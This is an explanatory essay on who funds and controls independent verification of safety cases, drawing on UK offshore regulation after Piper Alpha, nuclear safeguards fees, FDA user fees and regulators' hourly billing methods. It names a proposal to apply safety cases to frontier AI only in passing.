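# Who Pays for Independent Verification of Safety Cases

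## What a safety case is, who checks it and who can pay

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a particular system is safe enough to use for a stated purpose in a stated setting. The operator (the company that runs or wants to run the system) writes the safety case and submits it to a regulator, usually before a major decision such as starting up a reactor or bringing an oil platform into production. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) reports that by the late 1990s safety cases were explicitly required for military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed using them for the most capable AI models.

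An operator has a financial interest in the conclusion of its own safety case, so someone outside the company has to check the argument. A verifier is any outsider who checks all or part of a safety case and reports a judgement. The work is slow and takes skilled people, and hazardous industries have quite different arrangements for who pays them.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Bishop and Bloomfield, who worked at the London firm Adelard, break a safety case into claims about the system, the evidence for those claims, and the arguments that link the two.

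For example, the operator of an offshore platform might claim that a large leak at its gas compressor will cause an explosion no more than once in 5,000 years. Its evidence is three numbers, each based on records. Leaks of that size happen about once in ten years on similar machines. The automatic shutdown, in which gas detectors trip a valve that cuts off the supply, failed in one test out of fifty. Where gas has kept flowing in comparable spaces, it has ignited about one time in ten. The argument combines these numbers by multiplying 0.1 leaks a year by 0.02 and then by 0.1, which gives 0.0002 explosions a year, or one in 5,000 years.

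That multiplication assumes that the chance of ignition is the same whether or not the shutdown works. Suppose the faults that disable the shutdown also stop the ventilation fans, so that gas pools around the compressor and ignites half the time. The expected rate is then 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.001 explosions a year, or one in 1,000 years. This is five times the claimed risk, even though every test record is accurate. A verifier who audited only the records would pass this safety case. One who read the argument would ask about the fans, and one who visited the platform might discover that the detectors sit upwind of the compressor. All three services can be described as "checking the safety case", but their prices differ greatly.

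Bishop and Bloomfield allow deterministic and qualitative arguments as well as numerical ones. A deterministic argument could be a proof that the shutdown logic closes the valve for every combination of detector signals. A qualitative argument could be that the maintenance crew has the right training and follows a recognised standard. A piece of evidence can itself be the conclusion of a smaller safety case. For example, the claim about the shutdown might rest on a separate safety case for its software. This nesting allows different verifiers to check different pieces.

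Every safety case also has a scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. If the operator adds a second compressor, the old numbers no longer apply to the platform, and somebody has to revise the argument and check it again. Verification is therefore a recurring cost over the life of the facility.

Independent assessment can be expensive. The computer-based protection system of the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada needed around 50 person-years of software assessment, which Bishop and Bloomfield thought was probably more than developing the software took. The assessment also delayed the reactor's start-up, which cost many millions of dollars in lost income. An operator in that position cares at least as much about the verifier's speed as about its fee.

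### Piper Alpha and the end of the checklist

The UK offshore industry adopted safety cases because of the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental. On 6 July 1988, gas exploded in the platform's compression module, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen chaired the public inquiry, and the government published his report, with 106 recommendations, in November 1990. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament the same day that he accepted Cullen's conclusions (Hansard, 1990). Cullen mainly recommended that each operator formally assess its own installation and present the result as a safety case, and that no new installation start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. He also wanted the existing rules replaced mainly with rules that set goals, though he expected some detailed prescriptions to remain.

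For the compressor, a prescriptive rule might demand one gas detector for every so many square metres of deck. An inspector with a plan of the platform can check that in an afternoon, and an operator who has fitted the detectors has complied, even if the wind carries the gas away from all of them. Under a goal-setting rule, the operator has to show that its arrangements will catch a leak in time, by whatever means suit the platform. Barrell (1992), who ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, described the new regime's standard in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. An operator had to reduce risks to the lowest level that was "reasonably practicable". It could leave out a precaution only if the cost was out of all proportion to the risk, and the burden of proof lay on the operator.

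Checking whether someone has met a burden of proof takes more judgement than counting detectors, and more people. During the debate on Cullen's report, the opposition's Frank Dobson said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the fire. HSE's new division started in April 1991 with about 100 staff of all kinds, had 226 a year later and aimed for about 400 by 1994. According to Barrell, the government allocated £13 million for 1990/91, rising to £35 million for 1994/95. Not all of that growth was for reading safety cases, since the division also inspected platforms and investigated accidents.

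These sums are small next to what the industry spent. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the cost of compliance at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, including both writing the safety cases and remedial work on the platforms.

It is harder to establish whether the money made platforms safer. The same evaluation reported a substantial reduction in risk, but HSE took the figures from a limited number of operators' safety cases, so it was largely evaluating its own regime with the operators' numbers. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do. They also cite critics who say safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. If the critics are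 right, a cheap check or a timid reviewer may do more harm than no check at all, because people will rely on the result.

### Three kinds of check

The most familiar kind of check is the regulator's own review. Its staff read the safety case, question the operator and decide whether to accept it. Since the end of November 1995 it has been unlawful to operate an installation on the UK continental shelf without an accepted safety case. Under HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2024), the operator pays for all the time that inspectors spend assessing its safety case, from the day the document arrives until HSE communicates its findings.

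Sometimes a regulator lacks the expertise or staff to do all the work, so an outside expert does part of it and reports to the regulator, which still makes the decision. The North Sea had something close to this before and just after Piper Alpha, when every installation needed a Certificate of Fitness and bodies called certifying authorities did the examinations. In the 1990 debate, Wakeham defended his department's record by citing its 60 inspectors and the equivalent of 450 people working full time at the certifying authorities. If the two figures are comparable, people outside the government did most of the technical examination.

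The remaining kind of check comes from a verifier whom the operator hires. An amendment of 1996 brought this to the North Sea in place of the certificates, according to HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*. The current law is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), which since April 2026 has also covered offshore carbon storage and hydrogen. It obliges the operator to set up a verification scheme, under which an "independent and competent person" examines the parts of the installation whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent one. In the compressor example that would mean the detectors and the valve. (The Regulations keep the word "verifier" for this person alone, a narrower use than the one here.)

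HSE still judges the safety case as a whole, while the operator's verifier examines equipment, drawings and work in progress, and tells the operator what needs fixing. HSE noted in *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, its guidance on an earlier version of the law, that the independent person has no duties under the regulations. The operator or owner remains legally responsible for running an effective scheme.

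### Four questions about any arrangement

A verifier's independence depends at least as much on who chooses the verifier, who receives the report and who can end the engagement as it does on who pays. People who worry about independence usually ask about payment.

Whoever chooses the verifier can influence its work, because a firm that wants to be chosen again next year will think about what that person values, which might be rigour or might be avoiding trouble. If only the operator receives the report, it can keep bad findings to itself. The power to end the engagement matters most halfway through the job, when the verifier has found something odd and wants more time to look into it.

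Each of the four powers can belong to a different party. When HSE reviews a safety case, the operator pays but has none of the other three. Two more invented cases about the compressor above show how much arrangements can differ even when the operator pays.

Ash Energy asks three firms for quotes and picks the one it used last year. Under the contract, Ash's project manager can comment on the draft report before it becomes final, and Ash can end the work with thirty days' notice. The firm's engineer notices that the shutdown and the ventilation fans share a power supply, and she asks for two more weeks. Ash has a start-up date to meet and replies that the fans are outside the scope. Her firm delivers a report on the test records, which are accurate.

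Birch Energy also pays for its check, but the regulator picks the firm from its own list, pays the invoice and passes the cost on to Birch. The regulator and Birch receive the report on the same day, and only the regulator can stop the work. The engineer finds the same shared power supply, asks for the same two weeks and gets them, again at Birch's expense.

Ash's arrangement let the operator narrow the question just as it became interesting, while Birch's did not. The two engineers were equally competent, the money came from the same kind of source, and nobody at Ash lied or offered a bribe. A weakness of Birch's arrangement is that Birch has to pay for work it cannot limit.

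UK offshore law gives payment similar weight, at least on paper. A verifier counts as independent if it would not be examining anything for which it bears or has borne responsibility, or where its objectivity "may be compromised", and if it is sufficiently separate from the management responsible for what it examines. The test does not mention who pays. One could argue that a verifier with a single large client fails the objectivity condition, but a contract with the operator does not in itself disqualify it. Under regulation 9 of the 2015 Regulations, a verifier who finds that the operator has fallen short of the scheme's standards reports this to the operator, the same party that pays for the verification.

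Public funding does not guarantee effective inspection either. The inspectors who visited Piper Alpha worked for a government department and did not depend on Occidental for their pay. According to Wakeham, Cullen found no evidence that the department had put production before safety. But there were too few inspectors, and Dobson, quoting the report in the same debate, said that Cullen had judged their inspections superficial to the point of being of little use, and the inspectors "inadequately trained, guided and led".

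### Where the money can come from

Seven sources of money turn up across hazardous industries, or in proposals for new regimes:

- Taxation: the government pays for the check out of general revenue.
- Hourly fee: the regulator bills an operator for the time it spends on that operator's safety case, at a published rate.
- Fixed fee: the operator pays a set price for a given type of application, however long the check takes.
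- Levy: every operator in a sector pays a regular charge, whatever time its own safety case takes.
- Pass-through cost: the regulator pays an outside expert's bill and then charges it to the operator, as in the Birch case.
- Direct contract: the operator hires the verifier and pays it, as Ash did.
- Pooled fund: several operators pay into a fund from which a third body pays the verifiers, so that no operator pays its own.

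An operator can be subject to several of these arrangements at once. A North Sea platform owner, for example, pays HSE for its inspectors' time and separately hires a verifier for the platform's safety-critical equipment. Of the seven arrangements, only the direct contract normally gives the operator the other three powers as well as the duty to pay. If someone else is to hold those powers, they have to be assigned in the law or the contract.

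## Deciding whether taxpayers or operators should pay

Taxation is the only one of the seven sources under which operators pay nothing, so a designer must first decide whether they should pay at all. Britain charges them for both offshore and nuclear regulation. The arguments for charging operators are strong but incomplete, and governments that do so usually make exceptions.

### The case for charging operators

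Under the polluter-pays principle, which the OECD adopted for environmental policy in 1972, whoever causes pollution bears the cost of preventing and controlling it. The same reasoning applies to other hazards. The gas detectors around a compressor need checking only because a company compresses gas there, and that company keeps the profit.

Under the related user-pays principle, whoever receives a service should cover its cost. An operator benefits when the regulator accepts its safety case, because it cannot lawfully start without that acceptance. User-pays and polluter-pays usually lead to the same bill, but they can differ. Suppose a neighbour complains about a chemical plant, and an inspector spends three days there and finds nothing wrong. User-pays gives a weak reason to charge the plant, because it received no service it wanted. Polluter-pays gives a stronger one, because the plant's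 hazard was the reason for the visit.

Charging operators can also pass the cost of checking on to the people who buy the product. If a regulator spends £3 million checking a platform that produces 30 million barrels, the check costs 10p a barrel. Charging also affects design, which probably matters more. An operator might have to choose between a simple shutdown system that costs £1 million to check and a complicated one that costs £3 million to check but is £1 million cheaper to build. If taxpayers fund the check, the operator saves £1 million by choosing the complicated system, but taxpayers spend an extra £2 million, for a net loss of £1 million. If the operator pays for the check, the simple system is cheaper overall, so it chooses that one.

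The last argument is that a fee-funded regulator's budget grows with its workload. Each new applicant brings a new fee, so the regulator does not have to wait for a finance ministry to increase its budget. In practice, fee income does not follow workload so closely. The National Audit Office's *Financial management of fees and charges* (2025) examined British government services that were supposed to recover all their costs, and found that they recovered 88% on average in 2023-24. Departments took an average of 63 weeks to change a fee. Fees also remove only one cause of understaffing, because a regulator with enough money can still fail to hire. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adds an amount to its drug-review fees when it forecasts more applications, but according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, its main drug centre had filled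 only one of the four reviewer posts that this money was meant to support.

### The Treasury rule and the nuclear safeguards fee

British officials who want to charge for regulation start from HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the government's handbook on spending. Its standard approach is to charge the full cost of a service, including overheads, depreciation and the cost of capital, so that government neither profits from the people it charges nor leaves taxpayers to subsidise them. A minister who wants to charge less needs the Treasury's agreement and normally a plan to reach full cost within a reasonable time. Charging one group extra to subsidise another is not standard practice and normally counts as a tax.

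This rule is a firmer guide to how much to charge than to whether to charge at all. On whether to charge, HM Treasury says only that charges are a rational way to pay for some public services, because they remind users that the services have real costs. It also treats charges as a substitute for taxation, to be decided with the same care, and expects Parliament to legislate for them. Whether to charge is therefore still a political decision that ministers have to defend.

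Britain had to decide who should pay for nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspections that show a country has not diverted civil nuclear material into weapons. Safeguards are separate from nuclear safety, and their inspectors do not review safety cases, but the dispute over who should pay was similar. Until the end of 2020, the European body Euratom did most of this work in Britain. Taxpayers funded it through the national contribution to the EU, and operators paid nothing directly. After Brexit, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already charged operators for safety and security, took over the work. In *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020), the business and energy department (BEIS) proposed that operators should pay for most of it from April 2022.

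BEIS's impact assessment compared three options: taxpayers pay for everything, operators pay for everything, or operators pay but small holders of nuclear material are exempt. It estimated the cost of the regime at £123 million over ten years. Of that, £74 million would fall on Sellafield, Dounreay and Magnox, which the government owned, so about 60% of the money charged to operators would still have come from the public sector. The remaining £49 million was a transfer from other operators to the government, with no net cost or benefit to society as a whole.

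Officials could not put a monetary value on any benefit to society from charging. They preferred charging because they thought it appropriate for operators to pay, which is a judgement about fairness. They also mentioned that it gives operators a useful incentive to cooperate. ONR divides its overheads in proportion to the time its staff spend on each operator, so one that cooperates should get a smaller bill.

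Eleven organisations responded to the consultation, and those that would have to pay consistently opposed the fees. They argued that the state should pay because safeguards fulfil treaties it had signed. In its reply, *Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations* (BEIS, 2021), the government accepted that the treaties were its responsibility but answered that a nuclear industry could not exist in Britain without regulation. This is a fair user-pays argument. The government added that ONR already charged for safety and security, which shows only that the policy was consistent.

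The operators lost on the main point, but as a concession the government agreed to fund ONR's reporting under an additional agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and under cooperation treaties with other countries. That raised the taxpayers' share from £0.8 million to £1.4 million a year, about an eighth of the estimated first-year cost. The government also promised to review the fees every five years, starting by April 2027.

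### Three objections and their replies

The operators' treaty argument is one form of a more general objection that the public should pay for safety because the public benefits from it. People who live near a reactor gain from a careful check whether or not they buy its electricity, and we pay for most protection of this kind, such as the police, through taxes. The usual reply is that the check only protects neighbours from a risk the operator created. I find that convincing for the review of a particular safety case, but much less so for work that no single operator causes, such as drafting regulations or negotiating with other governments. A rough test is whether the work would still be needed without the operator.

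A second objection is that fees deter small applicants and those with new designs. A new kind of system takes longer to check because the regulator has to learn about it first, and the first applicant pays for lessons that its competitors will use. The incentive to pick whatever is cheap to check seemed beneficial in the example of the two shutdown systems, but it can also lead applicants to drop an unfamiliar design that is safer.

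Charging small operators raises different problems. Regulating small holders of nuclear material cost only about 5% of the safeguards budget, but BEIS expected that passing on this cost would add significantly to what many of these businesses spend. It also worried that a laboratory with a little uranium might not tell ONR about it if doing so led to a bill, and might skip a standalone workshop on the rules if ONR charged for attendance. A fee could then leave ONR knowing less about the hazard it exists to control. An oil company cannot hide a platform, but it can avoid asking the regulator an awkward question when it is billed for the regulator's time.

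Exemptions and discounts can deal with the second objection, but somebody still has to cover them. The government exempted the small holders and paid their share itself, and the United States charges developers of novel reactors a reduced rate. In Britain, the cost would probably fall to the taxpayer, because the Treasury dislikes cross-subsidy. In American drug review, Congress sets a formula for the total that companies must pay, so waivers raise everyone else's fees. The shift is large. FDA figures show that in the 2024 fiscal year, waived or excepted applications outnumbered paying ones by about 64 to 53, after weighting each by the size of its fee. Most of the exceptions were for drugs for rare diseases.

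The third objection is that fees could lead to capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. Critics fear that the regulator will come to treat the companies that fund it as customers. The simplest version of this worry is weak, because an operator must pay for the regulator's review whatever the regulator decides. It cannot take its business elsewhere, as it could with a verifier it had hired itself. Tax funding does not guarantee a vigorous regulator either, as the inspections of Piper Alpha showed.

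These replies don't address a subtler version of the objection. A fee-funded regulator may not need any one operator's money, but it needs the industry's as a whole and may have to bargain for it. The best way to test whether this affects decisions would be to study a regulator that makes many similar decisions, switched from taxes to fees on a known date, and leaves a record of which approvals turned out badly. The FDA's drug review comes closest to meeting these conditions.

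### How American drug companies came to fund their reviewers

Drug review resembles a safety-case regime in that a company must prove its case to a public regulator before it can sell. The company submits the results of laboratory work and clinical trials, and FDA staff judge whether the drug is effective and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Drug review is not itself a safety-case regime, because the company does not submit a structured argument about a particular installation.

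In 1992, the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), passed that year, let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to meet deadlines. Fees covered 7% of the review programme's cost in the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By the 2025 fiscal year they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion.

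Companies pay a fee when they apply and then an annual fee for each approved product. The FDA pools the money, so the fees do not pay for particular reviews. It aims to raise 80% of the money from the annual fees, which keeps its income steady. In the 2024 fiscal year, application fees were 25% below the estimate, but total collections missed the target by only about 0.1%.

Congress meant the fees to add to public money, not replace it. The FDA may therefore collect and spend them only if it also spends at least as much tax money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. In the 2025 fiscal year that minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million of tax money. The safeguard has weakened over time, because the minimum is now only about 16% of the programme's cost.

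The FDA now aims to approve or refuse 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods start about two months after submission. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*, the agency met all ten of its review goals for applications received in the 2024 fiscal year. Preliminary figures show that it approved 76% of that year's priority applications and 68% of the standard ones in the first round of review.

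These numbers fit regulatory consultant Steven Grossman's defence of the system in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, where he said the fee "buys timely reviews and more FDA reviewers. It does not buy yes." A regulator that turns down between a quarter and a third of applications the first time is not selling approvals. But judging whether its approvals were sound requires looking at what happened to the drugs afterwards, which a refusal rate does not measure.

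### What happened to the drugs

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after 1992 the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks just before its deadlines. The paper compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. The odds that a drug later left the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high, and the odds that the manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form were 3.3 times as high.

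Safety withdrawals are rare, so the first of these estimates is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be modest or enormous. FDA staff disputed the findings in the same journal later that year. Ambiguous trial results could also explain part of the pattern. A drug with such results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline undecided, and it is also more likely to have problems later. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only to the extent that the records include what made the drug difficult to review.

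In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut into discussion at the late stage when reviewers weigh their findings. This makes the hurry explanation more plausible, though it does not rule out the other one.

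Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, asked whether faster review had been worth it overall. They estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market because of PDUFA and valued the earlier access at $14 billion to $31 billion for patients and manufacturers combined, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved. For drugs submitted during the act's first two five-year periods and later withdrawn for safety reasons, their extreme upper bound on the harm was 56,000 years of life lost.

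Both results can be true. Faster review may have saved many more lives than it took, while the deadlines still led reviewers to approve some drugs that a few more weeks of work would have stopped. The estimate of the benefit depends on assumptions about drug prices and market power, and the estimate of the harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with serious side effects. Still, the gap between 140,000 and 56,000 is wide enough that I would not expect the net benefit to turn into a net harm easily.

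We can't learn much about capture from either result, because Congress introduced the fees and the deadlines together. Carpenter and his colleagues compared drugs by when the FDA approved them, within a system that fees were already helping to fund. A tax-funded regulator with the same deadlines might well make the same mistakes. The gains that Philipson and his colleagues measured came from quicker decisions, which Congress could also have achieved by using taxes to pay for the extra reviewers. Studying drugs whose makers paid no application fee wouldn't separate the two influences, because those drugs face deadlines too and the same pool of fees pays their reviewers.

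It would also be a mistake to apply the cost-benefit result to safety cases. Delaying a good drug by a month can lead to deaths, whereas the same delay to an oil platform mostly costs its owner money. The FDA can also withdraw a drug after the first reports of harm, but the first sign that a platform's safety case was wrong may be an explosion. The evidence about hurried decisions is therefore more relevant to these industries than the evidence about the value of speed, and a regulator that charges for reviewing safety cases should be cautious about promising deadlines in exchange.

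### Bargaining over the next five years

The strongest reason to worry about capture in drug review is the process for renewing the FDA's fees. The agency's authority to collect them expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, and Congress has generally accepted the results unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both sides know that if the authority lapsed, the agency would lose the income that covers three-quarters of the programme and would have to rely on its available reserve, which was enough for about eleven and a half weeks at the end of the 2025 fiscal year.

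The current authority expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA and the industry finished negotiating by May 2026, and the FDA released the proposed agreement for the following five years on 14 August, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The FDA held a public meeting in September and invited written comments until 16 October. It must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027.

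The proposal would generally keep the existing deadlines but let the FDA extend one once while a company responds to problems that inspectors found at its factory. This is sensible if hurried approvals are a danger. The proposal also includes an outside assessment of how the FDA conducts its first round of reviews. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the assessment because it thinks the FDA initially turns down too many applications that it later approves. At a meeting in April 2026, consumer groups instead raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and access to data for independent researchers, according to the minutes (FDA, 2026).

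In its slides for the *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, FDA describes the fee talks as excluding policy. The talks have not kept to that limit very well. The government wanted companies to run more early trials in the United States, and an early proposal was a $10 million penalty for running a drug's first human trial abroad. By April, BioCentury (2026) reported, the industry appeared to have negotiated this into a $2 million fee reduction for running that trial in the United States. The change affects where trials take place and does not lower any safety standard, but it shows companies using the fee to negotiate the terms of their own regulation.

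British nuclear operators had no such role in negotiations. They answered a consultation, but ministers decided, and the regulations could stay in force without the operators' agreement or a renewal every five years. The operators still had their objections heard and won £0.6 million a year. A designer who wants operators to pay can avoid bargaining with them by making the power to charge permanent and letting ministers or the legislature set the regulator's deadlines.

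## Charging operators for the regulator's own review

A regulator with the legal power to charge operators still needs a way to bill them for months of reading, meetings and emails. The billing method determines who pays when a review takes longer than expected, and therefore who has a reason to keep it short.

Regulators charge operators for their reviews in several ways. The two regulators that oversee the British North Sea charge by the hour at published rates. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has no published rate and divides its actual spending among operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges an hourly fee and an annual fee, and has now added caps. Australia's offshore regulator charges levies.

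### Which hours go on the bill

Suppose a company is preparing a safety case for a new North Sea platform. If it phones HSE to ask what a safety case has to contain, HSE doesn't charge for a short answer. If it then spends an afternoon with two inspectors discussing how to present its analysis of gas leaks, HSE charges for their time, because advice on a particular safety case is chargeable even before the company submits it. After submission, the company pays for the hours inspectors spend planning the assessment, reading the safety case, writing up their findings and questioning the company or its consultants. If an inspector later visits the platform to check whether it matches the safety case, HSE bills the visit as an inspection.

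To help operators budget, HSE publishes the time five past assessments took. A small gas platform with no permanent crew took 133 hours, a drilling rig 281, a pair of linked platforms 629, and a floating production unit 814. A novel cylindrical floating vessel took 1,110 hours. At the £332 an hour that HSE (2026) has charged since 1 April, these assessments would cost between £44,000 and £369,000. The novel vessel took the longest, which fits the worry that hourly fees burden new designs. This is weak evidence, though, because there are only five installations and they differ in many other ways.

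Operators pay for inspections as well as assessment. A typical offshore inspection takes a team of three about 30 working days in total, which costs roughly £74,000 at the current rate, and HSE inspects each installation up to twice a year. Over the life of a small platform, the operator will probably pay much more for inspections than for the review of its safety case.

HSE shares offshore regulation with OPRED, the part of the energy department that handles environmental protection and decommissioning. Both bill operators for inspectors' time, but they count travel differently. HSE counts from check-in for the flight until the inspector lands back onshore, while OPRED counts from when the inspector leaves the office until they return. If the drive to the heliport took three hours each way, OPRED would therefore bill the operator for six more hours than HSE would.

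They also differ on enforcement. HSE charges for preparing and serving a notice that orders an operator to improve something or stop work, and it keeps the money even if the operator appeals and wins. It stops charging for an investigation when a prosecution begins or, in Scotland, when the inspector's report goes to the prosecutor. OPRED's *Cost Recovery for Offshore Petroleum Functions* (2026) ends charging earlier, when formal enforcement starts. An operator can therefore end up paying HSE for a mistaken notice. OPRED has to fund its notices from other money, which gives it a small financial reason to settle matters informally.

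### What an hour costs

HSE's hourly offshore rate rose from £322 to £332 this April. Besides the inspector's salary, the rate covers managers, support staff, offices, computers, training, travel, depreciation, insurance, industry-specific research and the cost of writing guidance. An operator charged for the time HSE spends on its safety case therefore also pays for some of HSE's general work.

HSE's current hourly charges vary by industry (HSE, 2026). It charges £218 at a major chemical site and £253 at an offshore wind farm. Fee for Intervention, which HSE charges employers it finds breaking health and safety law, is £188 an hour.

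OPRED charges £256 an hour for specialists and £130 for administrative staff. According to HSE's *Cost Recovery by the OMAR Partnership*, the two regulators' rates differ because different laws determine which costs each may recover. OPRED's specialist rate is £76 an hour lower than HSE's single rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because HSE's rate already includes support staff and OPRED bills for its administrators separately. If a job takes ten hours of a specialist's time and four of an administrator's, OPRED charges £3,080, or £308 for each specialist hour.

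Published rates let an operator estimate its bill, but they can rise suddenly. On 7 July 2026, OPRED raised its specialist rate by 22%, from £210, because a review had found that the old rates did not recover the full cost. An operator whose application was under review that week could not avoid the increase.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out the full calculation behind the agency's hourly rate of $337. The agency adds up the pay of staff who do direct regulatory work, the cost of supporting their programmes and the cost of running the agency, for a total of $788.9 million. It then divides that total by the roughly 2.34 million hours it expects those staff to spend on direct work. This assumes the equivalent of 1,582 full-time employees, each doing 1,481 hours of direct work a year after leave, training and general administration.

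Only about $154 of this pays for the person doing the review. Programme support adds $49, and the agency's general running costs add $133.

These overheads explain why a shrinking regulator can become more expensive. The NRC expected to have about 121 fewer direct staff in the 2026 fiscal year, mostly because of voluntary resignations. Its general running costs barely changed, going from $314 million the year before to $312 million, so it had to spread these costs over fewer staff hours. This accounts for about $11 of the $19 increase in the hourly rate. Cutting a fee-funded regulator's reviewers to save operators money may therefore raise the hourly rate they pay.

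### Sharing out ONR's actual costs

ONR charges operators its actual costs instead of setting a rate, so it does not have to guess the right one. Its staff record the time they spend on each operator, and it divides the costs in the same proportions. It bills monthly or quarterly and recalculates the total for the year so far each time, so an operator can be in credit.

ONR's *How we charge for nuclear regulation* (2018) illustrates the method with invented figures. ONR spends £50 million in a year, of which £10 million goes to outside contracts for particular operators. One operator takes up 5% of the recorded time, so it pays 5% of the remaining £40 million, or £2 million. It also pays for £3 million of outside work that ONR bought for its case, for a total of £5 million. Another operator takes up 10% of the time and needs £2.8 million of outside work, so it pays £6.8 million. Because of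 the outside contracts, the first operator pays nearly three-quarters as much as the second, though it used half as much of ONR's time.

Under this method, an operator's bill depends partly on how much of ONR's time other operators use. Suppose a company that took up a quarter of ONR's time closed, and ONR's overheads stayed at £10 million. An operator with 5% of the original hours would then have one-fifteenth of the remaining hours, and its share of the overheads would rise from £500,000 to about £667,000, even though it had used no more of ONR's time.

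ONR can collect only what it spent, so it gains nothing by recording more hours, whereas HSE brings in another £332 for each extra hour it records. ONR's recorded hours affect only how operators share the cost, not the total. This should reassure operators who suspect a regulator of padding its timesheets, but it doesn't protect them from one that spends too much.

ONR considered a fixed price for an inspector's day and rejected it. It said that if income fell even 5% short, taxpayers might have to cover as much as £5 million, and that if income was too high, the surplus would go to the Treasury and ONR could not refund it. These are real risks, but HSE and OPRED accept them under the same Treasury handbook. ONR's decision protects its own budget but leaves operators less certain about what they will have to pay.

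### Outside experts and new reactor designs

ONR passes outside experts' bills on to operators at cost. According to ONR's *Our regulatory charges*, the experts come from consultancies, universities and elsewhere. If their work helps several operators, those operators share the bill in proportion to recorded time. ONR can charge operators for research contracts and legal costs in the same way. The NRC also generally bills for contractors separately from its hourly rate.

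As in the Birch Energy example, the operator pays for work it cannot control, but British law gives it some protection. Under *The Health and Safety and Nuclear (Fees) Regulations 2022* (2022), a fee may not exceed the costs the regulator has reasonably incurred. An operator could argue that a study was unreasonable, but it would need a good reason to think it knew better than the regulator what the study had to find out.

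The same charging system covers Generic Design Assessment, in which ONR examines a reactor design new to Britain without waiting for a plan to build it at a particular site. The vendor pays for ONR's time and any outside contracts. A power company that later wants to build the reactor still needs permission for its site, but ONR does not have to start again on the design.

Having the vendor pay for the assessment partly solves the problem of the first applicant paying for lessons that others will use. The later beneficiaries are mostly the vendor's own customers, so it can recover the cost in the price of its reactors, with each carrying a quarter if it sells four. The risk is still large for a small company with one design, because if it sells no reactors, it has paid for a review that nobody will use.

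Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016), in *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, interviewed inspectors and the companies they regulate. They found wide agreement that assessing a design once was a good principle and would probably save money in the long run, but also concerns that ONR could run the programme more efficiently. ONR commissioned the study, so its praise for the regulator deserves some caution, perhaps more than its criticism does. The study also found that ONR's charges for approving packages that carry radioactive material seemed likely to make at least some small British companies stop developing them.

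### Checking and disputing a bill

British regulators must send an invoice that states the work they did, its cost and the period it covers, and the operator has 30 days to pay. HSE's offshore invoices also give the date, place and number of hours for each activity and name the inspector who did it. OPRED and ONR send a breakdown before the invoice, so an operator can question an entry it does not recognise before the payment deadline starts to run.

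Under the dispute procedure ONR described in 2018, an operator has ten days from the date of an invoice to object, and must still pay the part it accepts. A senior finance official checks the time records and calculations with help from a deputy chief inspector. The operator can then appeal to ONR's executive management team, whose decision is final. Disputes with OPRED over charges go up to its director. At HSE, a dispute about an operational matter that affects charges goes to a review group that includes industry representatives, and then to senior officials. American applicants send disputes to the NRC's chief financial officer.

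In all of these procedures, the body that sent the bill also hears the complaint. An operator may be reluctant to accuse inspectors of wasting time while those inspectors are deciding whether it can start production. HSE reduces this awkwardness by keeping inspectors out of invoicing and debt collection. A charging scheme could go further by having an outside auditor compare the hours billed on a sample of similar cases. An operator sees only its own invoices, so it has little basis for judging whether 400 hours was reasonable.

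### Annual fees and levies

Some of a regulator's work isn't part of any particular review. HSE and ONR include much of the cost of this work in their charges for time. The NRC recovers much of it through an annual fee that licence holders pay whether or not they have an application under review.

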